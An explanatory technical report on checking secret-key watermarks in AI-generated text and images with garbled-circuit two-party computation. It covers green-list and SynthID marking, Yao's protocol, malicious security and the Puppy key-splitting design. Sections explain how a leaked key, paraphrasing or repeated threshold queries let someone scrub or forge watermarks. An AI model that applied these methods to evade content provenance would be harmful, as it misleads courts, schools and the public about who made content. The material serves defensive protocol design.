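# Secure two-party computation for detecting secret-key watermarks in AI-generated text and images

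## Why detecting a watermark usually needs a secret key

A watermark in AI-generated text or images is a statistical pattern that people do not notice but software can detect. The provider of a generative model builds it into the model's outputs so that they can later be recognised as machine-made. Most schemes use a single secret, the watermark key, both to embed the pattern and to detect it, so nobody without the key can run the test. This excludes many who have a reason to test content, such as newspapers, courts, schools, or a company that wants to know whether a chatbot wrote its own reports. The provider cannot safely give them the key, because anyone who has it can also remove the watermark or add it to content that the model never produced.

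Secure two-party computation (2PC) is a family of cryptographic protocols in which two parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. In watermark detection, one party's input is the key, the other's is the text or image, and the output is the detection result. The classic technique is Yao's garbled circuit, an encrypted version of the computation that one party prepares and the other runs. The function the detector computes affects how much computation and communication the protocol needs and what it can protect.

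A watermarking scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation draws a random key. Insertion uses the key to steer the model while it generates. Detection takes the key and a piece of content and decides whether the content is watermarked, normally by comparing a score with a threshold. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines image watermarking in more detail, with separate steps for extracting a hidden message and verifying it, but the basic structure is the same. The paper also adopts a rule of thumb from cryptography that the algorithms may be public and security must depend on the key alone. Nearly every scheme now in use is symmetric, meaning that insertion and detection use the same key.

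### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in the choice of tokens. Before each new token, their software computes a seed from the token or tokens just before it. A random number generator uses the seed to split the vocabulary into a "green" list holding a fraction γ of the tokens and a "red" list holding the rest. The software then adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token, and the model samples as usual.

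If ten continuations are about equally good, the bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green one. But it has almost no effect when one continuation is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack". The watermark is therefore weaker in computer code and memorised passages than in free prose.

In the secret-key version, a pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key) turns the last few tokens into the seed. The detector uses the key and the preceding tokens to rebuild the green list at each position, then counts how many tokens are green. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a public mode that uses no secret key. Anyone can then check for the watermark, but they can also see exactly which words to change to remove it.

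To see how many green tokens are enough, take a text with 200 scored tokens, a green fraction of one half, and a tolerated false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of the EU's code on marking discussed this length with major providers as the cut-off for very short texts. The detector doesn't score the opening tokens, because they lack a full context. A careful detector also counts a repeated combination of context and token only once, since the repeat always has the same colour and adds no evidence.

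The test starts from the assumption that whoever wrote the text had no access to the key. Each scored token is then green with probability one half, independently of the others, as if someone had tossed a coin for it. This holds only if the keyed function behaves like a truly random one, which *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) calls the "standard idealization". The number of green tokens X then follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation √50, or about 7.1. The chance of seeing g or more green tokens is

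Pr[X ≥ g] = Σ C(200, i) / 2²⁰⁰, summed from i = g to i = 200,

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of 200. At g = 130 the sum comes to about 13.3 in a million, slightly more than the ten in a million allowed. At g = 131 it drops to 6.9 in a million. The threshold is therefore 131.

A writer without the key would produce a text with 131 or more green tokens about seven times in a million attempts. This is not the probability that a human wrote a text with that many green tokens. If a school tests a million unmarked essays, it should expect about seven false alarms, and if none of its students used the marked model, every positive will be false. A count below 131 is much weaker evidence about where the text came from. The text may come from another company's model, someone may have edited it, or the subject may have left the model little freedom in its wording.

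Marked texts usually score well above the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured an average of 159.5 green tokens in 200 with a bonus of δ = 2. Their slightly looser threshold of about 128 green tokens, four standard deviations above the mean, detected 98.4% of marked texts. Most of the missed texts were close to passages in the model's training data.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a green-list variant designed for detection through an oblivious pseudorandom function. Using the exact binomial test at the one-in-100,000 level, the researchers detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and got six false positives in a million unmarked ones. In the same experiment, an older variant called SelfHash produced 136 false positives in a million, nearly fourteen times the expected ten. This shows that the test's coin-toss assumption can fail in practice, even though the binomial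 arithmetic is exact.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has the longest record of any text watermark in a large product. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme. It also derives a seed from the key and the most recent tokens (four in the paper's experiments), but it replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. In a small example with three rounds, the model draws eight candidate tokens from its own distribution, and three keyed functions each give every candidate a 0 or a 1. The first round compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second and third rounds do the same with the second and third functions, and the final winner becomes the next token. To detect the mark, the key owner recomputes these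 values for every token and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. With exactly two candidates per match, the scheme leaves the model's probabilities for the next token unchanged on average over the seeds. In Google's live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings with and without the mark differed by 0.01%, well within chance. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since based the watermark for its Claude models on SynthID-Text.

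### Two kinds of image watermark

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. One kind of watermark hides a keyed pattern in the starting noise. An early scheme, Tree-Ring, sets concentric rings in the noise's frequency spectrum to zero. Another, Gaussian Shading, draws the noise only from one secret region of all possible noise. Both leave statistical traces that a determined observer can find. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) instead uses a key that defines an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. To mark an image, the software draws a codeword of plus and minus signs, gives those signs to otherwise ordinary random noise, and has the model generate the image from that noise.

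Detection runs the process backwards. An inversion procedure estimates the starting noise from the finished picture, and the detector reads off the signs and uses the key to check whether they are close enough to a codeword. Error correction is needed because the estimate is never perfect and because people crop and compress pictures. Only the final check uses the key. The inversion takes far more computation, but it needs only the model and no secret.

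The other kind of watermark uses a neural network as its secret instead of a short key. This network, the extractor, reads a hidden string of bits out of an image. Cao and colleagues trace the approach to HiDDeN, which trains two networks together, one to hide the bits in a picture and one to recover them, penalising both wrong bits and visible changes. Newer schemes fine-tune the image generator so that every image it produces carries the string. The detector runs the extractor and measures how well the recovered bits match the provider's. Because the provider keeps the extractor secret, running detection under encryption means protecting all of the network's weights and using every one of them in the computation, which is far more work than counting green tokens.

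### What a leaked key allows

An attacker may try to scrub a watermark or forge one. Scrubbing means altering marked content until the detector no longer finds the mark, while preserving the content's value. Forgery means producing content that the detector accepts although the key owner's system did not generate it. A leaked key makes both easy, because anyone who has it can privately run the detector as often as they like and see the colour of every word.

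An attacker scrubbing a 200-token text with 160 green tokens, about the average in the experiments above, has to get the count down to 130. If each green list depends on one preceding token, replacing a token redraws its colour and that of the next token. Without the key, he replaces words blindly, and each of the two tokens goes from an 80% chance of being green to a 50% chance. He removes 0.6 green tokens per replacement on average, so he needs around 50 replacements. With the key, he can look for replacements that are red and also turn the next token red. Each one removes up to two green tokens, so 15 replacements would be enough if suitable words exist, though in practice he would need a few more. The key also lets him count the remaining green tokens, so he can tell when to stop.

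Keeping the key secret doesn't fully prevent scrubbing. An attacker can have another language model paraphrase the whole text, and Luan and colleagues found that paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme they tried. Someone with the key, however, can remove the watermark while keeping nearly all of the original wording.

Having the key makes a bigger difference for forgery. Cao and colleagues' formal definition of unforgeability covers only attackers who do not know the key, because anyone who has it can forge the mark. They can run any language model with the same green-list bonus, or swap green synonyms into a human-written paragraph until the count reaches 131. They can start a diffusion model from noise with the right signs and generate any picture. If they have the extractor network, they can adjust the pixels of an existing photograph until the network outputs the provider's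 string. A forged mark can make an abusive text appear to come from a company whose model never wrote it, or discredit a genuine photograph by making it test as synthetic. Replacing a leaked key protects only later outputs, and a positive result under the old key proves very little.

So the key has to stay secret, but this makes the detector's answers hard to trust. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a lawsuit in which a model's owner claims that a rival has used its outputs without permission, and offers a watermark test as evidence. The court asks how it can be sure that the owner ran the test honestly. The owner could disclose the key, but an eavesdropper may then learn it and use it to remove watermarks. If the owner keeps the key secret, the court has to take the owner's word for the result.

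### Who wants outside detection

The demand is partly legal. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text and to make the output detectable as artificial. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission announced the final version of a voluntary code of practice on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code sets out practical steps for meeting the duties, and roughly 190 companies have committed to it, according to the legal commentary *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.

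Older systems have had longer to comply. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would add marking to its existing Claude models during a transition period. That period has probably just ended, because the news digest BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* dates the marking duty to 2 December 2026.

Anthropic has committed, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August onwards, starting at launch, and it applies this worldwide. It has also promised an interface through which outsiders can test a text, but the trade site CMOtech UK found no details of how it would work. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for the mark.

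California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large AI providers to offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. The requirement doesn't cover text, so the law gives Californians no right to a tool for checking whether a chatbot wrote a letter.

When outsiders can check for a watermark, they mostly do so through a website that the provider runs. Google's SynthID Detector is the best-known example. The user uploads a file, and Google tests it with its own key and returns the result. The potential reach is large. Luan and colleagues cite a count of more than ten billion pieces of content marked with SynthID, and OpenAI has also adopted it for images. For a newspaper checking a picture that is already public, such a portal may be enough.

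A detection portal works less well for confidential material. Luan and colleagues consider an organisation that wants to check its own internal reports or proprietary code for AI-written passages. To use a portal, it must send those documents to an AI company and trust the company's answer. In their view, because the key cannot leave the provider, a legal duty to make marked content detectable is in practice a duty to run a service that answers queries. The security of that service then matters as much as the strength of the mark.

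One advantage of a portal is that the operator sees what people submit, so it can notice someone sending hundreds of slight variations of the same text to find out which words change the detector's result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended this kind of monitoring from the outset. A protocol that hides the content from the key owner makes such monitoring impossible.

### The parties, and three meanings of "publicly verifiable"

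Three roles recur in protocols that try to improve on a portal. The key owner, usually the AI provider, generates the watermark key and marks outputs with it. The content holder has a text or image and wants to know whether it carries the mark. Some designs add a helper, an untrusted third party that holds part of the key, or an encrypted form of it, and takes part in detection in the owner's place. The owner then does not have to answer every query, but the protocol must keep the key safe from the helper as well.

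A content holder may try to learn the key, or may want to use detection results to remove the watermark from a text. A key owner may want to see the content, and may also have a reason to lie, for example if a positive result would link its model to a scandal.

Many papers describe detection as "publicly verifiable", but the phrase has different meanings in different papers. Detection is *publicly runnable* if outsiders can get an answer with someone's help. A portal already allows this, but its operator sees the content. Detection is *publicly checkable* if outsiders can check an answer that someone has already given. Duan and colleagues use "public verifiability" in this sense, with the key owner running the test and attaching a proof that it did so correctly. A watermark is *publicly detectable* if anyone can find it using only public information, as with watermarks that use a public key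 for detection. Luan and colleagues use "publicly verifiable" for a scheme of this last kind, whose detector anyone can download and run.

The court in Duan and colleagues' example needs an answer it can check, and a public proof would work well because the text is already in evidence. The organisation with confidential reports needs a test it can run without exposing them, so a proof that requires publishing the text would be useless to it. Two-party computation is meant to solve the organisation's problem. In its basic form, it convinces only the people who took part and doesn't give them any proof they could show a judge.

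## How a garbled circuit computes on two private inputs

Andrew Yao introduced garbled circuits in the 1980s. According to Hoang (2013), in *Foundations of Garbled Circuits*, the two papers usually cited for the technique, from 1982 and 1986, do not describe it. Yao explained it in talks, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson wrote the earliest account. Lindell and Pinkas (2006) gave the first complete security proof in *A Proof of Security of Yao's Protocol for Two-Party Computation*.

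The garbler prepares the encrypted circuit, and the evaluator runs it. In watermark detection, suppose the key owner is the garbler and the content holder is the evaluator. There are good reasons for this choice, which depend on how each party could cheat.

### The detector as a circuit

A Boolean circuit consists of wires, which each carry a single bit, and gates, which combine those bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 only if exactly one of its inputs is 1. These two gates and a constant 1 are enough to compute any function on fixed-length inputs.

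In the circuit for a green-list detector, some input wires carry the bits of the key and others carry the text. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token's number fits into 16 bits, so a 200-token text needs 3,200 input wires. The gates compute the colour of each token, count the green ones and compare the total with the threshold of 131. Every gate runs regardless of the inputs, so the order of the steps reveals nothing about them. But both parties know the circuit's size and layout, so the content holder reveals roughly how long the text is unless it pads the text to a standard length.

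Engineers rarely draw such circuits by hand. In *A systematic approach to practically efficient general two-party secure function evaluation protocols*, Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider (2013) describe compilers that translate ordinary programs into gates. They also note that multiplying two ℓ-bit numbers by the school method takes on the order of ℓ² gates. A detector that contains a neural network therefore needs a large circuit, because neural networks perform many multiplications.

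### One AND gate, worked through

For every wire in the circuit, the garbler draws two random strings called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. The evaluator holds exactly one label per wire and, because both labels are random, cannot tell which bit it stands for.

Real labels are usually 128 bits long, but four bits are enough to follow the arithmetic. Take an AND gate whose input *a* is a bit of the key and whose input *b* is a bit of the text. Its output is *c*. The garbler has drawn these labels:

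- for *a*: A₀ = 0110 and A₁ = 1101
- for *b*: B₀ = 0011 and B₁ = 1000
- for *c*: C₀ = 0100 and C₁ = 1111

The garbler now prepares a table with one row for each combination of inputs. Each row hides the correct output label. To fill a row, the garbler feeds the two input labels into a hash function, a public function whose output looks random, and XORs the result with the output label.

The last bit of each label, the select bit, determines the order of the rows. The two labels on a wire always have opposite select bits, and the garbler decides at random which label gets the 1. The evaluator can therefore use the select bits to find its row without learning what its labels mean. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, trace this point-and-permute trick to Beaver, Micali and Rogaway. The hash values below are made up for the example.

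| Select bits | Labels that open the row | Bits they stand for | Output label inside | Hash of the two labels | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A₀ = 0110, B₁ = 1000 | 0, 1 | C₀ = 0100 | 1001 | 1101 |
| 0, 1 | A₀ = 0110, B₀ = 0011 | 0, 0 | C₀ = 0100 | 0111 | 0011 |
| 1, 0 | A₁ = 1101, B₁ = 1000 | 1, 1 | C₁ = 1111 | 0101 | 1010 |
| 1, 1 | A₁ = 1101, B₀ = 0011 | 1, 0 | C₀ = 0100 | 1100 | 1000 |

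The garbler sends only the last column. Suppose both input bits are 1, so the evaluator holds 1101 and 1000. Their select bits are 1 and 0, which point to the ciphertext 1010. The evaluator hashes its two labels, gets 0101, and XORs this with 1010 to obtain 1111. This is C₁, the label for 1, but it looks random to the evaluator. The evaluator cannot decrypt the other rows because each requires a label it doesn't have. With 128-bit labels, guessing a missing one is infeasible.

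The string 1111 then serves as an input label for the next gate, and the evaluator works through the circuit this way until it reaches the output. The garbler supplies a decoding table that links each output label to its real bit. A detector that outputs only yes or no has a single output wire, so the table has two entries.

### How the evaluator gets its input labels

The garbler can send the labels for its own input. If the first bit of the key is 1, the garbler sends the 1-label for that wire, and the evaluator sees a random string.

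The labels for the text are harder to deliver. The content holder can't ask for the ones it needs, since this would reveal the text. The garbler can't send both labels for every wire either, because the content holder could then run the detector on any text it liked. Oblivious transfer solves this with a protocol in which a sender offers two strings and a receiver obtains one of them. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

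A well-known construction by Naor and Pinkas uses public-key encryption. The garbler picks a random number, and the evaluator must choose two public keys whose product equals it. The evaluator can generate one public key together with its private key, but the product then fixes the other public key, and the evaluator cannot find the private key for that one. The garbler encrypts the 0-label under the first public key and the 1-label under the second. The evaluator has put the key it generated in the position of the label it wants, so it can decrypt only that label. Both public keys look equally random to the garbler.

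Yao's protocol needs one oblivious transfer for each bit of the evaluator's input, or 3,200 for the 200-token text. Public-key operations are slow, so implementations use them for only a small number of transfers, then use fast hashing to extend these into as many as they need. *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2012) used this method, and oblivious transfer took up only a small fraction of the running time. The number of messages does not depend on the circuit's size, but the encrypted circuit grows with every gate.

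### Free XOR and half gates

The encrypted gates account for most of the traffic, and Zahur and colleagues describe network bandwidth as the main bottleneck. A four-row table of 128-bit ciphertexts takes 64 bytes. Later optimizations halved that size for AND gates and eliminated the table for XOR gates.

The labels in the example follow the pattern behind free XOR, a technique by Kolesnikov and Schneider. The two labels in each pair differ by the same string, R = 1011, which the garbler keeps secret and uses for every wire in the circuit. Suppose *a* and *b* also feed an XOR gate. The garbler sets the gate's 0-label to A₀ ⊕ B₀ = 0101 and its 1-label to 0101 ⊕ R = 1110. The evaluator gets the output label by XORing the two input labels it holds, so the garbler sends nothing for this gate. For example, an evaluator holding A₁ and B₁ gets 0101, the label for 0, which is right because 1 XOR 1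 is 0. The other three combinations also come out correctly, since two copies of R cancel and a single copy turns a 0-label into a 1-label.

An AND gate still needs ciphertexts, but the garbler can omit one of the four by choosing the output label so that the first ciphertext is all zeros. The remaining three take 48 bytes. Zahur and colleagues reduced this to 32 bytes by splitting each AND gate into two halves.

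Let *r* be the select bit of B₀. The garbler knows it. The evaluator's own label for *b* has the select bit *s* = *b* ⊕ *r*, so the evaluator knows *s*, which reveals nothing about *b* because *r* is random. Since *b* = *r* ⊕ *s*,

*a* AND *b* = (*a* AND *r*) ⊕ (*a* AND *s*).

In the term *a* AND *r*, the garbler knows one of the inputs. If *r* is 0, the answer is always 0, and if *r* is 1, the answer is *a*. Two rows are therefore enough. Write G for the 0-label of this half gate's output and H for the hash function. The rows are

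H(A₀) ⊕ G and H(A₁) ⊕ G ⊕ *r*R,

where *r*R means R if *r* is 1 and a string of zeros otherwise. The garbler sorts the rows by select bit and chooses G so that the first row is all zeros. It sends only the other one.

In the term *a* AND *s*, the evaluator knows *s*. If *s* is 0, it needs E, the 0-label of this half gate's output. If *s* is 1, it needs the output label that matches *a*. It gets this label by XORing the string E ⊕ A₀ with the label it holds for *a*, which gives E if that label is A₀ and E ⊕ R if it is A₁. The garbler therefore encrypts E under the *b* label whose select bit is 0, and E ⊕ A₀ under the *b* label whose select bit is 1. Setting E to the hash of the first of these *b* labels again makes the first ciphertext all zeros, so the garbler sends only the second.

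XORing the two results requires no ciphertext, so an AND gate needs two ciphertexts of 128 bits each, or 32 bytes in total. The evaluator has to compute two hashes per AND gate instead of one, but Zahur and colleagues still measured running times up to 25% shorter than before, because the parties had less data to send.

### The smallest gates so far

Zahur and colleagues also proved that two ciphertexts were the minimum for every practical technique known at the time. Rosulek and Roy (2021), in *Three Halves Make a Whole*, got below this minimum by cutting labels in half and using random control bits to determine how the evaluator combines the pieces. Each of their AND gates takes 1.5 × 128 + 5 = 197 bits, a little under 25 bytes, but requires about 50% more hashing.

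Two 2025 papers cut the size of garbled circuits much further, to one bit per gate. *Garbled Circuits with 1 Bit per Gate* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hash with a form of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The garbler sends a short encrypted random seed, and both parties expand it, still encrypted, into one random bit per gate. The garbler then sends one correction bit per gate to turn the random bits into a working circuit. *A Unified Framework for Succinct Garbling from Homomorphic Secret Sharing* (Ishai, Li and Lin, 2025) reaches the same size by a different method and goes below one bit per gate for circuits arranged in layers.

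| Scheme | Bits per AND gate | Bits per XOR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Four-row table with select bits | 512 | 512 |
| Free XOR, one row omitted | 384 | 0 |
| Half gates (Zahur and colleagues) | 256 | 0 |
| Three halves (Rosulek and Roy) | 197 | 0 |
| One bit per gate (Liu and colleagues) | 1, plus the seed | 1 |

Garbled circuits this small take a long time to make. *BitGC Made (More) Efficient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 5 bits per AND gate and none per XOR gate as a faster compromise. Garbling AES-128, an encryption function often used as a benchmark, took two minutes on one processor core and produced 4 kilobytes. That is enough for about 6,400 AND gates, for which half gates would need about 205 kilobytes. Sending the extra 200 kilobytes takes longer than two minutes only on a connection slower than about 13 kilobits per second, which is below dial-up speed. Ishai and colleagues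 suggest using very small circuits when someone has to broadcast a circuit or store copies of it in many places. A detection query is a private exchange between two parties, so half gates or three halves remain the sensible choice.

Li and Song (2026), in *Breaking the Ω(|C|κ) Barrier on Garbled Circuit Size*, made progress with plain hashing too, showing that the size per gate need not grow with the statistical security parameter κ, which bounds the chance of a security failure. The size still grows with log T, where T is the number of hash queries an attacker can make (log T is 80 for 2⁸⁰ queries). The result concerns growth rates and doesn't yet give smaller circuits in practice.

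### What the security definition promises

Cryptographers define a protocol's security by comparing it with an imaginary trusted party, called the ideal functionality. For watermark detection, the key owner would give this party the key, the content holder would give it the text, and it would run the detector and give the content holder the result. A protocol is secure if taking part in it reveals no more than this arrangement would.

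The precise definition of security depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn extra information from the messages it sees, while a malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way.

Lindell and Pinkas state the semi-honest version in terms of a simulator. Let *x* be the key, *y* the text and *f* the detector. The content holder's view consists of its own text, its own random choices and every message it received. The protocol keeps the key safe if there is an efficient algorithm S for which

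S(*y*, *f*(*x*, *y*)) and view(*x*, *y*)

are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. The simulator S never sees the key. If the content holder could extract something about the key from the real messages, it could extract the same thing from the simulator's imitation, so whatever it learned must already have followed from the text and the answer. A second simulator, which gets the key but not the text, plays the same part for the key owner.

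For Yao's protocol, the simulator builds a fake circuit in which all four rows of each gate contain the same output label. It then creates a decoding table that maps the final label to the known answer. The evaluator can open only one row per gate, so it can't tell that the other three contain the same label.

Later work separated the garbled circuit from the protocol around it. Hoang's thesis, which builds on joint work with Bellare and Rogaway, treats garbling as a tool in its own right and defines three properties for it:

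- *Privacy*: the garbled circuit, the input labels and the decoding table together reveal nothing about the inputs beyond the output.
- *Obliviousness*: without the decoding table, they do not even reveal the output.
- *Authenticity*: the evaluator cannot produce a valid output label other than the one it gets by running the circuit honestly.

Obliviousness is useful when the evaluator should run the circuit without learning whether a text is watermarked. Authenticity matters when the garbler wants the evaluator to send back the result. A content holder acting as evaluator can withhold a positive result, but it cannot forge the label for a negative one. This requires that the decoding table not list the output labels in the clear, since the evaluator could copy one. The table can contain their hashes instead.

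### Why each query needs a new circuit

Security depends on the evaluator, here the content holder, having only one label for each wire. If the key owner reuses a garbled circuit for a second text to save bandwidth, the content holder gets both labels for every input bit where the two texts differ. If they differ in 20 bits, it can mix the labels to test about a million texts.

With free XOR the damage is far worse. The two labels on every wire differ by the same R, so a content holder who has both labels for one wire can XOR them to recover R. In the worked example, someone with 1101, 1000 and R = 1011 can calculate the other two input labels, 0110 and 0011, and open all four rows. Three rows contain 0100, and the one opened by 1101 and 1000 contains 1111. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so 1101 and 1000 must be the labels for 1, which reveals a bit of the key. The content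 holder can repeat this gate by gate to learn the secrets the circuit was meant to hide.

The garbler must therefore draw new labels and send a new garbled circuit for every query. It can do much of this work in advance, but the total computation and communication still grow in proportion to the number of texts.

### What a dishonest party can do

Basic Yao protects the two parties unequally. If the oblivious transfer is secure against malicious parties, a malicious content holder acting as evaluator gets only one label per wire, however it behaves. It can enter a different text, but it was already free to choose the text. Wang, Ranellucci and Katz (2017), in *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation*, note that standard garbling is for this reason already secure against a malicious evaluator. Hoang points out that the usual garbling constructions are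 secure only if the input doesn't depend on the garbled circuit, so the parties should complete the transfers before the garbler sends the circuit.

A malicious garbler can garble a different function without the evaluator noticing, because all ciphertexts look random, as Lindell (2015) explains in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*. An AI provider that wanted to avoid a scandal could send a circuit that outputs "not watermarked" for every text. One that wanted to spy could send a circuit that outputs one bit of the text, then learn that bit from how the content holder acts on the result.

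Selective failure is a subtler attack. Suppose the garbler sets its own bit *a* to 1 and replaces the ciphertext 1010 in the table above with junk. If the text bit *b* is 0, the evaluator opens a different row and the computation works normally. If *b* is 1, the evaluator opens the junk row and gets a label that matches nothing in the decoding table. If it then complains or asks to try again, the garbler learns that *b* was 1. The garbler can do the same during oblivious transfer by offering a valid 1-label and a junk 0-label for a chosen bit of the text.

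Both ways of spying depend on the evaluator's reaction. Huang and colleagues observe that the evaluator's input stays private even from a malicious garbler if the oblivious transfer is secure against malicious parties and the evaluator doesn't reveal its output. So a company that tests its own reports and keeps the results secret, including any failures, doesn't expose those reports, but it can't be sure the results are correct. A newspaper that publishes a story based on a test reveals the result, so it has no guarantee of privacy or correctness.

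The key owner should therefore be the garbler. The watermark key protects everything the provider's model has ever marked, while the content holder risks one text at a time. If the content holder were the garbler, a malicious one could garble a circuit that outputs a bit of the key. In Puppy, a protocol that splits the key between the content holder and an untrusted helper, the helper takes part in the provider's place.

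### Cut-and-choose and authenticated garbling

In cut-and-choose, the garbler prepares many garbled versions of the same circuit. The evaluator picks some of them at random and asks the garbler to reveal all their labels, to check that they compute the right function. It then evaluates the rest. The parties have to make sure that every circuit receives the same inputs. In the classic version, the evaluator must also take the majority answer even when it has caught the garbler cheating, because stopping would give away information about its input.

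In the versions that need the fewest circuits, a dishonest garbler succeeds only by guessing in advance exactly which circuits the evaluator will check. With 40 circuits, the chance of guessing correctly is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Wang and colleagues give 40 as the typical minimum. Each copy of an AND gate takes 32 bytes, so 40 copies take 1,280 bytes.

Huang and colleagues tested dual execution, a compromise that needs less computation. The two parties run Yao's protocol twice, swapping roles in between, and then use a secure comparison to check that both runs gave the same answer. A cheating party can learn at most one extra bit of the other side's input. That may be acceptable when two companies compare data once, but a watermark key has to stay secret over many queries. A content holder that learned a new bit each time could recover a 128-bit key in 128 queries, unless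 the key's owner stopped answering after a failed comparison.

Authenticated garbling, which Wang and colleagues introduced, needs only one circuit. Selective failure works against a standard garbled circuit because the garbler knows the random mask bit on every wire. The evaluator sees only the real bit XORed with the mask, but a garbler that learns a particular row failed can use the masks to work out the real bits. In authenticated garbling, each mask is the XOR of two random bits, one held by each party, so neither party knows the mask. The two parties also hold the encrypted tables in shares. A garbler that corrupts a row can still make the protocol fail, but whether it fails does not depend on the evaluator's text.

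The garbler could still flip one of its bits to change the answer. To prevent this, the evaluator holds a secret string Δ and, for each of the garbler's bits *r*, another secret string K. The garbler holds the tag M = K ⊕ *r*Δ. When the garbler uses *r*, the evaluator checks that the tag equals K ⊕ *r*Δ. To pass off the opposite bit, the garbler would need the tag M ⊕ Δ, but it doesn't know Δ. The parties can prepare the masks and tags before they know their inputs or even the function.

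The table gives the running times that Wang and colleagues measured on a local network. SHA-256 is a common hash function. The times exclude a fixed set-up of about 20 milliseconds for the initial oblivious transfers.

| Protocol | AES | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest Yao | 2.1 ms | 9.6 ms |
| Best earlier cut-and-choose, single run | 42 ms | 434 ms |
| Authenticated garbling, single run | 16.6 ms | 157 ms |
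| Authenticated garbling, average over 1,024 runs | 6.7 ms | 84.8 ms |

A single maliciously secure run therefore took about 8 times as long as a semi-honest one for AES and 16 times as long for SHA-256. Most of the extra time went into preparation before the inputs were known. After that, authenticated garbling took less than a millisecond for AES.

The extra traffic has since become small. In *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced the data sent in the busier direction to 261 bits per AND gate, compared with 256 for semi-honest half gates. Their other version minimises the total in both directions and needs about 300 bits. Khambhati, Vural and colleagues (2025) call authenticated garbling the leading framework for maliciously secure two-party computation with a fixed number of rounds. With so little extra traffic,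 there is little reason to leave the content holder exposed to a dishonest key owner.

### What the definition leaves open

Even full malicious security only makes a protocol as good as the ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that cannot check whether its inputs are genuine. A key owner can enter a random string instead of the real watermark key. The protocol will then correctly run the detector on the wrong key and almost always report that a marked text is unmarked. To prevent this, the owner must publicly commit to its key beforehand, and the protocol must verify that the owner enters the same key.

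The security definition also does not protect the output. Huang and colleagues stress that even fully secure protocols leak information about the inputs through the result, and that the leak can be substantial when the adversary controls its own input. In the extreme case where the agreed function returns the key, a perfectly secure protocol still reveals it.

A detector reveals much less per query, but how much depends on what the parties agree to compute. If it returns the number of green tokens, the content holder can change one word, run it again and see whether the count rose or fell. If it returns only yes or no, the content holder can do nearly the same with a text that sits exactly at the threshold of 131, where losing one green token changes the answer from yes to no. The trusted party in the definition would answer both queries, so the protocol allows them too, and a content holder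 who makes enough of them can find out which words to change without seeing the key.

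## Puppy: splitting the key between a content holder and an untrusted helper

A key owner that acts as garbler must prepare a new circuit for every query, so it has to keep a server running for as long as anyone might want to test something. *Puppy* (İşler, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) moves this work to an untrusted third party, the helper. It splits the watermark key into two pieces that are useless on their own, and gives one to the content holder and the other to the helper. These two parties can then run the detector together while the key owner is offline.

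The paper calls the result "publicly verifiable". In this report's terms it is publicly runnable, because a content holder gets an answer with the helper's assistance but gets no proof to show anyone else.

İşler and colleagues designed Puppy with data marketplaces in mind, where sellers offer datasets, images and machine-learning models. A seller who spots a suspicious copy can test it in private, but has to reveal the watermark key to convince the marketplace. After that anyone can remove the mark, so the seller can prove ownership in public only once. One earlier remedy, a certificate from a trusted authority, still discloses the key. Another is to embed many small marks and reveal one key per dispute, but the seller eventually runs out. Zero-knowledge proofs, a third remedy, keep the key secret, but the seller has to be online to produce a new one for each check. Puppy is meant to allow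 any number of checks on any symmetric watermark without involving the seller in them.

### How the owner splits the key

The owner prepares each asset once, in a phase called ownership generation:

1. It draws a watermark key and marks the asset with it.
2. It draws a fresh encryption key and encrypts the watermark key.
3. It splits the encryption key into two shares.
4. It gives the buyer the marked asset, an identifier and one share, which the paper calls the authorization token.
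5. It gives the helper the same identifier, the other share and the encrypted watermark key. Together, the share and the encrypted key form the assignment token.

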